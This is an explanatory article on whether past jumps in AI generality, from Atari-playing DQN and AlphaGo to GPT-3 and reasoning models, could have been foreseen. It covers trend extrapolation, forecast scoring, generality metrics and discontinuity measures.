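# Could Past Jumps in AI Generality Have Been Foreseen from Earlier Trends?

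## The transitions in question and how to test whether they were foreseeable

AI forecasting is the attempt to predict what AI systems will be able to do and when. Much of the literature concerns when machines will match people at nearly every job. Between about 2013 and 2026, the leading systems became far more general, in steps that changed what kind of program they were. A narrower question, for which the outcomes are already known, is whether someone with only the data available at the time could have foreseen each step.

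Generality here means the range of tasks one system can do without anyone rebuilding or retraining it for each. A transition is a shift to a new kind of leading system that has a wider range. Around 2013 researchers began to use one learning program for many video games, training a fresh copy on each. By 2020 one language model, a program that predicts text, could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic in response to typed requests. From 2024 developers trained language models to reason at length before answering and used them as agents, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight.

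### How these systems learn

All of these systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units with a number called a weight on each connection. Training adjusts the weights whenever the output differs from the target. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that training performs.

Reinforcement learning is training by reward. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave a network only the screen image, the list of possible moves, the changes in the game score and a signal that the game had ended. As the network plays, training adjusts its weights so that it better estimates how much future score each move will bring. Estimating this is hard because the points for a good move may arrive thousands of steps later. With the same design and settings across seven Atari games, the method beat earlier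 learning methods on six and a human expert on three.

Researchers no longer had to build a new system for each Atari game, but they still had to retrain it. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage (2018) explained that the field's Atari scores came from copying an untrained system and training each copy on its own game. Strictly speaking, each trained copy therefore had a generality of one game.

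In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word at every point in an enormous body of text. Its loss is its average prediction error. If the model gave the correct next word a probability of 0.5, that word adds −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, to the total before averaging; at a probability of 0.9, it adds about 0.11. A pretrained model then usually needed fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of one task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports that this usually took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. The paper's own model, GPT-3, could often perform a task after being given 10 to 100 examples in its input, with no change to its weights. This method, called few-shot prompting, let one trained system take on a new task as soon as someone described it.

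Developers make a reasoning model by taking a pretrained language model and applying reinforcement learning to the chains of steps it writes before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model o1, reported that o1 scored 74% on a hard mathematics exam for American high-school students, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. o1's accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. The exam serves as a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks that lets people compare systems over time.

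### Fixing the date

We can test whether a change was foreseeable by picking a date and using only what people had published by then. We extend the trend, or take a forecast already on record, and compare it with what happened. If the outcome is above the trend, we can express the gap as years of progress at the old rate.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, ran this test on the costs of 53 technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. They took each possible year in turn, pretended not to know the future, fitted a trend to the few years before and forecast up to 20 years ahead. The exercise, called hindcasting, gave them more than 6,000 forecasts with known outcomes. It also let them check a formula for how wrong such forecasts should be. Suppose the forecaster averages the last m yearly changes (in the logarithm of cost) and extends that average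 τ years. If each year's surprises are independent, the expected squared error, in units of the ordinary year-to-year variance, is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

The τ term reflects the accumulation of yearly surprises. The τ²/m term reflects error in the slope, which the forecaster has estimated from only m changes and which matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. With m = 5, the typical error is about 1.5 times the usual yearly fluctuation one year out, 4.5 times at five years and nearly 8 times at ten. With m = 20, the five-year figure falls to about 2.6. A forecaster with a short series should therefore expect large errors even when the trend has not changed, so a miss alone is weak evidence of a jump.

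Farmer and Lafond found that some trends broke, but not often or badly enough to make extrapolation useless. This is only partly reassuring for AI. A solar panel from 1980 and one from 2013 are much the same product at different prices. A network trained to play Breakout and a model that writes French are different products, so no cost curve for the first would have led anyone to predict the second.

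So "was it foreseeable?" needs splitting into separate questions:

- Will progress continue?
- How high will a known score go?
- When will it get there?
- Which kind of system will become general?

A forecaster can do well on some of these and badly on others, as happened with computer Go. Programs had played at around strong amateur level for years, and according to Plaat's *Learning to Play* (2026), specialists expected grandmaster-level play to be at least ten years away when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. They correctly expected programs to reach that level eventually, but they were wrong about when. Many had also been wrong about how, because until 2013, Plaat recalls, people in the field widely thought neural networks too slow and too inaccurate for games.

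The last question is likely to be especially difficult. Luke Muehlhauser, in a 2016 review of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, argued that capabilities are probably easier to forecast than the technical solutions behind them, because economic incentives are tied to the capabilities. For example, it is easier to predict how much computation a given sum will buy in twenty years than which chip architecture will supply it. But a transition is by definition a change in the kind of system. Someone could have predicted every Atari score correctly through 2019 without foreseeing that the next general system would be a text predictor.

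### Choosing the curve afterwards

In January 2017 Brundage published a list of dated forecasts, each with a stated confidence. They covered Atari and other game environments, Go, StarCraft, speech recognition and the transfer of skills between tasks. None concerned how well a program predicts text, though Brundage mentioned language tasks as possibly worth tracking and admitted to knowing less about them. Three years later, GPT-3 made text prediction the main trend to track. A smooth line in language model loss from 2017 onward shows that the trend existed, but not that a reasonable person in 2017 would have picked it out.

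Knowing how events turned out can also distort memory and judgement. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, had students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and judge the chances of four possible outcomes. Some students also read that one of the outcomes had occurred, which was often false. Reading this raised the outcome's judged probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It also changed which facts students considered relevant. They considered the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" highly relevant if they believed the British had won, but much less so if they believed the Gurkhas had.

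FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one successful replication of the work, from 2021 with 890 participants, and two failed ones, from 2024 and 2025. The figure of 10.8 points therefore deserves little weight. The problem with choosing curves doesn't depend on that figure, because it is a selection problem that would affect even an analyst with a perfect memory.

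Even careful researchers can select trends with hindsight. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 because the full data showed no statistically significant improvement. One of those was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1975 wouldn't have had the data to exclude them. The best protection is to use the measurements that people at the time called important, and to count the trends that didn't lead to a transition along with the one that did.

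### What a forecaster had to go on

Benchmark trends are the most direct evidence, since they record what systems did. But a benchmark covers only the tasks somebody thought to include, and it stops being informative once the best systems approach perfect scores. OpenAI reported in September 2024 that two standard mathematics tests no longer separated the leading models.

Computing power is also an attractive basis for forecasts because a developer knows the size of a planned training run before it starts. But it is hard to predict abilities from a number of operations. The older method was to estimate when computers would match the human brain. Muehlhauser gave this very little weight, because estimates of the brain's computation differ by many orders of magnitude and good algorithms can make up for missing hardware. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to real training runs, are a much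 better method, but they usually predict loss, and the forecaster still has to work out what a model with that loss can do. Brown and colleagues noted that loss correlates well with performance on many tasks. This correlation is useful for forecasting performance on tasks that are already tested, but much less useful for forecasting an ability nobody has thought of measuring.

Expert judgement can reflect things that trend curves leave out, such as a hunch that a new kind of system is about to work, but it is also the hardest evidence to check. Farmer and Lafond list herding, shared information and vested interest among its faults, and point out that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. Muehlhauser cites a 2012 review by Mullins suggesting that quantitative trends typically forecast technology better than experts do. Expert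 judgement and trend extrapolation are also not fully independent. Well-known extrapolations of hardware by the futurists Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil may have influenced what experts later told survey-takers, so agreement between a survey and a hardware curve is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Scoring a probability

Many forecasts come as probabilities, and one outcome can't prove a 70% forecast wrong. With enough forecasts, one can check calibration, which means checking whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability. These probabilities ran from near 0 to near 1, but the observed frequency of rain in the groups ran only from 7% to 50%, so the forecaster needed to adjust the scale. In Brundage's list for 2017, three of the five resolved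 forecasts at 60% came true and one of the three at 70%, but these are too few cases to judge calibration reliably.

Calibration is also cheap. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help to anyone deciding about an umbrella. The Brier score rewards confidence as well, provided it is justified. It is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Three of Brundage's forecasts show the arithmetic:

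| Forecast for the end of 2017 | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best median Atari score is 300–500% of a human tester's | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| A system exceeds 120% of the human score on the game Montezuma's Revenge | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| No human has beaten AlphaGo in a match | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |

The mean is 0.54/3, or 0.18. One fairly confident miss costs far more than two hits do.

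Brundage reported a Brier score of 0.22 for the whole list. The published sum has twelve terms, including a sub-forecast that Brundage had said would not count, and leaving it out gives 0.21. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. Seven of the eleven forecasts came true, and answering with that base rate, 7/11, every time would have scored a slightly better 0.23. Levermore (2023) calculated 0.21 for the experts in a 2016 survey, again from few data points. Brier's ten example forecasts of rain beat their base rate by far more, scoring 0.19 against 0.42. (The original formula adds the errors for rain and for no rain, so both figures need halving to compare with the others.) Weather forecasters can also estimate the base rate in advance from long records. In AI, as Brundage observed, nobody knows how much of the year-to-year movement is predictable at all.

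The same list weakly suggests that extrapolating from past results worked better. Brundage's three forecasts extrapolated from Atari scores average 0.12, while the three that Brundage traced to a few bullish experts, or to the "hotness" of a research area, average 0.45. This comparison calls for caution because Brundage was looking for the causes of failures, and the second group contains only failures. The Atari successes also depend on counting scores from systems that used much more computing power or game experience than earlier ones, and the forecasts hadn't said whether that was allowed. Judged at the compute of the earlier papers, all three would have failed, and their average would also have been 0.45.

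## How generality can be measured and what would count as a jump

An Atari score shows how well a program plays one game but not how many other things it can do. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure that range, but disagree about which tasks to include, how to weight them, and whether to credit a system for what it can already do or for how quickly it learns.

### Averaging over every task

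Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, included every task that a computer could simulate. They model a task as an environment that sends an agent observations and rewards and receives actions in return. Chess fits this description, and so does guessing coin tosses for money. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all such environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, with a maximum of 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves its weight. An environment with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

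Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low on this measure. It earns a high reward in only one environment, which has little weight because it is fairly complex, and next to nothing elsewhere. Legg and Hutter argue that a crude program that keeps statistics on which actions have led to reward would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

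That seems the right ranking for generality, but nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can compute K for every environment. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the score depends on the reference computer used to define K, and that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less almost completely determine the score, though nearly all environments are more complex than that. Translation and programming presumably take far more than 100 bits to describe, so progress on them would hardly affect Υ.

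Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects to scoring skill at all. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can buy skill at almost any task, so Chollet measures how efficiently a system acquires it. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience),

and the measure is the average over a chosen set of tasks, weighted by their value. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before training. Experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the solution that is still missing if one has only the starting system and the simplest program that did perfectly in training. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task of difficulty 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.4 and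 the other 0.9, their ratios are 1.0 and 0.5, so the first counts as twice as intelligent on that task.

Chollet's definition treats a network trained on Breakout as a "skill program" and the training procedure that produced it as the intelligent system. The Atari method therefore looks fairly broad if we score the procedure and very narrow if we score a trained network. Few-shot prompting complicates this, because one could treat the trained GPT-3 as the learner. Any relevant knowledge it absorbed in pretraining would then count as priors and lower its score. That is reasonable for measuring learning efficiency, but much less useful for finding out how many tasks a system can do without retraining.

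### Separating breadth from level

Existing tests also tend to mix up how widely a system succeeds with how hard the tasks are. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, separate the two by plotting an agent's success rate ψ(h) against task difficulty h. Capability is the area under the curve:

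Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh.

Generality is the reciprocal of the curve's spread. The spread is small when success falls off steeply at one level of difficulty and large when failures occur at every level. An agent that solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it is fully general, even if that difficulty is low. An assistant that could do a huge range of trivial chores would therefore have high generality and low capability.

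Their worked example has two agents that both average 0.625 over six tasks. The first gets a partial score on every task, while the second gets zero on two of them, so the first looks broader. Sorting the questions by difficulty makes the second look broader, because it reliably answers the easy questions and fails the hard ones. The first fails some questions at every difficulty level, including all those in one subject area.

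In their data, one person solving letter-series puzzles had higher generality than a machine but lower capability. On a simple reinforcement-learning test, machines were more general than people of similar capability. So this kind of generality isn't a human speciality, at least on small sets of tasks. The weak point is the difficulty scale, which researchers can base on properties of the task, such as its number of components, or on how many other agents fail it. Many AI systems will look erratic on a human scale of difficulty simply because some tasks that are hard for people are easy for machines, such as multiplying ten-digit numbers.

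### Comparing systems with people

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the best-known scale of this kind, the Levels of AGI (artificial general intelligence), in 2023. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" one outperforms everyone. On this scale, AlphaGo is a virtuoso but narrow system, and the AI systems of about 2024 are "Emerging AGI", the level below Competent.

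The scale has five grades of performance but only two of breadth, narrow and general. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticised this in 2025 and proposed five degrees of breadth based on the number and diversity of tasks a system masters. Their criticism is hard to answer when the scale is used to detect transitions, because a general system could go from a hundred kinds of task to ten thousand without its breadth label changing.

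*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song et al., 2025) offers a finer scale. It gives ten points to each of ten broad abilities, so a score of 100 means matching a well-educated adult on all ten. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard model of human cognition that psychologists derived from a century of test results.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
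|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The profile of scores across abilities is more informative than the total. Of the 30 points gained, 17 came from three abilities on which GPT-4 had scored zero, so a little over half of the improvement was in breadth. Some of that gain is less impressive than it sounds, because GPT-4 could not process audio at all. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 and still have a form of amnesia because it cannot store memories.

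One response is to use a geometric mean, which penalizes gaps. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) does this, and a single zero, for culture, lowers GPT-4's general knowledge score from 80 out of 100 to 6.3. But the geometric mean of any set of scores that includes a zero is zero. Replacing the zero with 0.0001 gives 6.3, while replacing it with 1 would give about 40. The size of the penalty therefore depends largely on the arbitrary small number that replaces the zero.

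Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) concludes that existing tests still miss parts of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that definitions based on human test batteries don't settle whether performance that depends on a prompt should count. This matters a great deal for GPT-3, which took on new tasks through prompting.

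### One factor behind many benchmarks

A statistical approach needs no theory of cognition. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general factor explained the pattern. Language models show the same pattern. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) analysed the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, two levels of mathematics, programming and advanced science. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, and here that sum captured 90% of it. Five unrelated tests of equal weight would give about 20% in a large sample, and the usual figure for people is 40–60%.

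Part of this share arises simply because later models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the time trend from each benchmark, the share fell to 77%. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, found a share of 66% across 591 models. The factor may have weakened when reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models from March 2023 to March 2024 and 64% among those released after September 2024. But the later group contains only four models, far too few to establish a change.

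Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses the same regularity to build its Capabilities Index. The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a steepness a. The expected score is then

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d))).

Epoch AI estimates all of these numbers together from an incomplete table of benchmark results. Two models that were never run on the same test can still be compared if results from other models link their tests. The curve also accounts for benchmarks on which models already score close to 100%. With a = 1, raising C from d to d + 2 lifts the score from 50% to 88%, while the next two units lift it only to 98%. The capability scale's zero point and unit are conventions, so a capability score of 150 doesn't mean 50% more capability than a score of 100.

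A strong common factor makes a forecast of one overall number meaningful, since progress on one of these benchmarks usually goes along with progress on the others. But it is much weaker evidence of breadth. The factor describes differences between models, so a test that every model fails drops out of the analysis. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing long-term memories, and comparing them by the common factor would not reveal that gap. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out more generally that such a factor is a property of a population and can't give the generality of any one member.

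Chollet compares the factor to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and do sit-ups well, so a set of sports tests would produce a general fitness factor, but even the fittest person couldn't survive on Venus. The Capabilities Index likewise doesn't measure ability outside its tests. Its steeper slope from 2024 is evidence that models improved faster on benchmarks, not that they could do more kinds of task. A network trained on Breakout would score nothing on written tests, so the index can't compare the Atari systems with the language models that followed them.

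### Measuring a jump in years

Whatever the measure, we need a rule for deciding when a new result is far enough above the old trend. The research group AI Impacts expresses the gap in years:

D = (observed score − trend score) / earlier yearly rate.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a score that had been rising by 2 units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years. The earlier trend would have reached only 610, so the gap, D, is 190/2, or 95 years of progress at the old rate. AI Impacts calls a gap of at least ten years "substantial" and one of at least a hundred "large". It calls a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke an established trend, rather than departing from a trend that was uncertain to begin with.

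The result can depend heavily on the scale. Suppose a system's score rises from 10 to 40 over four years and then reaches 160 in the fifth. On a linear scale, the earlier rate is 7.5 a year and the trend gives 47.5 for the fifth year, so D is 112.5/7.5, or 15 years, which is a substantial discontinuity. On a logarithmic scale, quadrupling again in one year amounts to four years of progress at the earlier rate, so D is 3 years, which is too small to be notable.

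AI Impacts' researchers choose between linear and exponential trends by eye and lean towards exponential ones in unclear cases. The choice of trend can change how large a jump appears. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which fits the earlier ships better.

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 trends. Ten events, including the first nuclear weapons and the first non-stop transatlantic flight, produced robust jumps equal to more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Another 53 events produced smaller or less robust jumps. Twelve of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump, and about 1.4% of new data points were such jumps. These rates are closer to upper limits than to averages, because the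 researchers picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps.

The two AI trends in the set had no substantial jump. AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to neural networks, was less than ten years ahead of trend, though that trend was based on only two years of results. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* tracks the best program's rating from 1984 to 2018 and finds no jump of more than ten years. The largest was four years, in 2008, when the testers introduced a stronger program and faster hardware at the same time. The chess record is good evidence that skill at one well-studied task can grow steadily for decades, but it has no bearing on generality because every program only had to play chess.

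Grace (2020) found in *Discontinuous progress in history* that fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress at some point, and that in fourteen of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. Grace describes this as a quick finding that needs checking. If it holds up, it matters a lot, because the old rate of progress may no longer apply after a jump.

### A test for a jump in generality

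The following test is a synthesis of these proposals, and none of the works above puts it forward as a whole. It uses two measures:

- **Breadth:** the number of unrelated families of tasks in which one trained system reaches a pass mark, with no further training for any of them.
- **Cost of adding a task:** the labelled examples, computing power or staff time needed to bring the system up to the pass mark in a new family.

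A jump in generality requires breadth to be well above its earlier trend and cost to be well below its earlier trend. Both gaps should appear on linear and logarithmic scales, and both should exceed the error expected when extrapolating from so few years of data. The analyst should choose the task families and the pass mark using only what people at the time considered important. The families should include easy tasks, or a system that does many simple things would appear to do nothing.

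Each trained copy of the 2013 Atari system played only one game, so its breadth was the same as Deep Blue's. Adding a game took less staff time than before but still required a complete training run. The system therefore fails the test, although it was an important step towards building specialist systems with less work.

GPT-3 is a much stronger candidate. Translation, question answering and arithmetic give it a breadth of at least three if the pass mark is lenient. If the pass mark is the score of a model fine-tuned for the task, its breadth could be much lower. Compared with fine-tuning, few-shot prompting cut the number of examples needed for a new task by a factor of at least ten and perhaps more than ten thousand. Pretraining took a lot of compute, but it doesn't have to be repeated for each new task.

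GPT-3 made a large difference on both measures, but we can't credibly convert that difference into a number of years. There seems to be no established series from before 2020 for how many task families a fixed model could handle or how many examples each new one required, and AI Impacts doesn't calculate a discontinuity with fewer than two earlier points. If we instead give every earlier system a breadth of one, the earlier rate is zero, and D is infinite only because we are dividing by zero.

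### Does everything jump on some metric?

The choice of metric can make a change look sudden. For example, AI Impacts notes that weekly seltzer deliveries to one street would soar if one household discovered the shop. It therefore excludes measures that somebody has constructed to contain a jump or that nobody cares about.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* also sets aside measures that start from zero. For example, the number of scooters of a new brand rises from zero on the first day of production, without a comparable effect on how far people can travel per dollar. If a change is important, some broader measure that people already valued should also jump. The test therefore counts tasks done by any trained system, because a count of tasks done by prompting would start from zero with the first models that could be prompted.

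The same page discusses whether AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned several board games, was a jump in playing many games with one system. It reaches no conclusion because nobody had checked whether researchers had been trying to improve on that measure. (AlphaZero's developers also trained a separate copy for each game, so its breadth in the sense used here was one.) There is at least some evidence of interest in generality at the time, since Brundage's forecasts for 2017 included the transfer of skills between tasks.

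These replies address contrived metrics, but the choice of metric still matters. Grace found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend for product features, such as the size of a ship, and 0.7 for other trends. If most developers in the 2010s were pursuing higher scores on single tasks, breadth was closer to a side feature, and a jump in breadth would be less surprising than a jump in those scores. A pass mark can also make steady improvement look like a jump, so one should check the underlying scores too.

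A real jump on a broad measure can still be foreseeable. Planes were getting faster for years before 1919, but they had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The intercontinental missile of 1957 is an even clearer case. An unpowered missile has to travel extremely fast to cover that distance at all, so the first one to cross the ocean was bound to beat every plane by a wide margin. Grace argues that someone who had followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump, though not from the record for crossing the Atlantic.

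## Game-playing systems, 2013 to 2019

Forecasters in the 2010s had some of their best data on games, because games have clear scores and researchers reported results on the same ones year after year. If trends could predict any part of AI progress at the time, they should have predicted progress in games.

### What carried over between games

DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, called its Atari method DQN and by 2015 had extended it from seven games to 49. DeepMind's next famous system, AlphaGo, combined neural networks with search. One network suggested promising moves and another estimated who was winning, so the search could concentrate on a few of the enormous number of possible continuations. According to the World Economic Forum's *This Google AI just thrashed its former self at Go* (2017), AlphaGo first learned from 30 million expert moves and then improved by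 playing against itself. Brundage noted in February 2016 that its search also used some hand-coded features of Go.

DeepMind then removed much of what was specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero (2017) started from the rules alone and overtook the original AlphaGo after three days and about five million games against itself. AlphaZero used nearly the same procedure for chess and for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Scientific American's *“Superhuman” AI Triumphs Playing the Toughest Board Games* raised the question of whether such an algorithm would also succeed at games with less-defined rules. MuZero (2019) was a partial step toward such games. It learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of relying on programmed rules, so DeepMind could use it for Atari games as well as board games.

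| System | Games | What was general | What was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2013–2015) | 49 Atari games | Network design and settings | New weights for every game |
| AlphaGo (2015–2016) | Go | The combination of networks and search | Expert Go games and hand-written Go features |
| AlphaZero (2017) | Go, chess, shogi | Learning algorithm | A separate network and programmed rules for each game |
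| MuZero (2019) | The same three and 57 Atari games | Learning algorithm, with no programmed rules for planning | A separate network for each game |
| AlphaStar (2019) | StarCraft II, a strategy game | Learning methods | A separate network for each of the game's three factions |
| OpenAI Five (2019) | Dota 2, a team battle game | A training algorithm that OpenAI also used on a robot hand | One game, with 17 of its more than 100 characters |

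Brundage described work of this kind in 2016 as "general approaches for building narrow systems". In *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse* (2016), the computer scientist Littman called AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol "a relatively narrow achievement". But later systems built on the methods, and Google DeepMind (2026) describes AlphaProof, which proves mathematical statements, as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture.

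Some systems were exceptions to the rule of one network per game. In 2018 DeepMind used a method called IMPALA to train a single network on 57 Atari games. Its median score was about 60% of a human tester's, compared with about 190% when separate networks learned one game each. Later that year, DeepMind raised the single network's median to about 110% by rescaling the rewards, so that games with large point totals no longer dominated training. Each network could play dozens of games, but the games all ran on one console and the network had practised every one. Under the test for a jump in generality, the games would probably count as one family of tasks. The results also don't show that learning some games makes a new one easier to learn.

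### Brundage's Atari forecasts

Brundage tracked the best score that any single method achieved across several dozen Atari games. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches random play and 100 matches a professional game tester. The median is more informative than the mean because an enormous score on one game can pull the mean up.

In April 2016 Brundage drew a straight line and an exponential curve through the past results, and a month later he predicted a median score of 190–250% by the end of the year. Two DeepMind papers reported scores near the bottom and top of that range, and Brundage counted the forecast as roughly right. The later review put the best 2016 score at about 250% if researchers tuned the settings for each game, but only about 150% if they used one group of settings throughout. The forecast was therefore less accurate for the second score, which is the more general measure.

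The forecast for the end of 2017 was 300–500% with 80% confidence, and 400–500% with 60% confidence. It came from extending the curves again and covered both steady and accelerating growth. Ape-X then reached 434%. It ran many copies of the program at once, and these sent their most useful experiences to one central learner. This approach took far more computing power and play than earlier systems had used. The best result with compute comparable to those earlier systems was 223%, from Rainbow, which combined several recent improvements to DQN.

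The best median rose by a factor of 2.9 from the untuned 150% of 2016. As a rough estimate, Rainbow alone accounts for a factor of 1.5, or a little over a third of the rise on a logarithmic scale, and the rest came from Ape-X's greater resources and different design. The forecast was right mainly because someone decided to use more resources, and the curve contained no information about that decision except that researchers had tended to use more in the past.

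Brundage also gave a 70% chance that a system would match A3C, a 2016 method, with 5% of the data. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher who helped judge the forecasts, first assumed that A3C had used about 320 million frames of play. On that assumption, Rainbow had needed 7–8% as much data, and the forecast had narrowly failed. A check against two other papers suggested a figure nearer one billion, so Bellemare changed the verdict to a success. In 2021, EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, reached a median score above human level after about two hours of play per game, and Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether this broke the trend in learning speed.

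Brundage had expected a clearly superhuman score on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires a player to explore for a long time before earning any points. One run in 2016 had scored that high, but nobody could reproduce it reliably. The median score doesn't reveal such failures. With 57 games, a method could score zero on its worst 28 without changing its median, so even within Atari the main curve didn't measure breadth.

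Brundage gave a 60% chance that a program using deep learning (neural networks with many layers) would finish in the top three of an annual StarCraft competition, and the best such program finished fourth. A longer-range forecast put the chance of a program beating a professional player by the end of 2018 at 50%. AlphaStar did so in December 2018, though DeepMind didn't announce it until January 2019. The matches used one map and one faction, and the program could see more of the map at once than a person can. By October 2019, AlphaStar played all three factions with a more human-like view of the map and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

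Brundage's forecasts had an overall Brier score of 0.22, but their accuracy was uneven. Having a trend to extend was one advantage, and Brundage also attributed the unevenness to familiarity, having followed Atari research much more closely than speech recognition. All four misses overestimated progress, but some forecasts had no upper limit, so they couldn't have missed by underestimating it.

The direction of research was harder to predict than the scores. In January 2015, Brundage expected DeepMind to move on to newer and harder video games, and guessed that by 2016 it would have mastered many games from around 2000. Instead, DeepMind kept publishing on old Atari games, built new test environments and turned to Go.

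### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

In January 2016, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the leading Go program Crazy Stone, was among the specialists who had expected a longer wait, and had suggested in *Wired* that it might take ten years. In *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, Conn (2016) quotes Francesca Rossi of IBM as saying that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon".

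Brundage knew of no systematic survey behind the ten-year figure and found people who had expected a shorter wait. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, predicted that Go would take five years at most. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted superhuman play in four years, which was one year too early. That is impressive for such a simple method, but progress slowed afterwards, so extending the trend with later data would have given a less accurate date. Brundage thought that Yamashita would probably have moved his date back if asked again in 2015.

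A better warning came from advances in neural networks. In late 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey trained an eight-layer network on professional Go games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it beat the traditional program GNU Go in 86% of games without any search. *MIT Technology Review* ran a headline saying that neural networks looked set to beat the best human players. A similar result with DeepMind co-authors led Brundage to predict in January 2015 that DeepMind would probably make big progress on Go within two years. People who followed neural networks could see the warning, much as people who followed rocket speeds could foresee the intercontinental missile, but it was much harder to see in a list of Go programs' ratings.

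How far AlphaGo exceeded the old trend depends partly on its hardware. The smallest version in DeepMind's tests, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. The largest used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. In these tests, more hardware alone raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. A player rated 200 points higher should win about three games in four. DeepMind also had a team of 15–20 people, while Facebook's rival project had one or two.

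Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has long argued that AI could gain abilities very suddenly, drew the opposite lesson from AlphaGo. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he pointed out that in two years Go programs went from never threatening a professional to being so superhuman that developers were losing interest. DeepMind achieved this by improving and simplifying the design, and ended up discarding centuries of human Go knowledge. In a passage quoted in Issawiki's *AlphaGo as evidence of discontinuous takeoff*, Yudkowsky adds that AlphaGo broke the trend despite containing little new technology. Its technical precursors were gradual improvements, but they wouldn't have formed a smooth line on a graph of Go strength.

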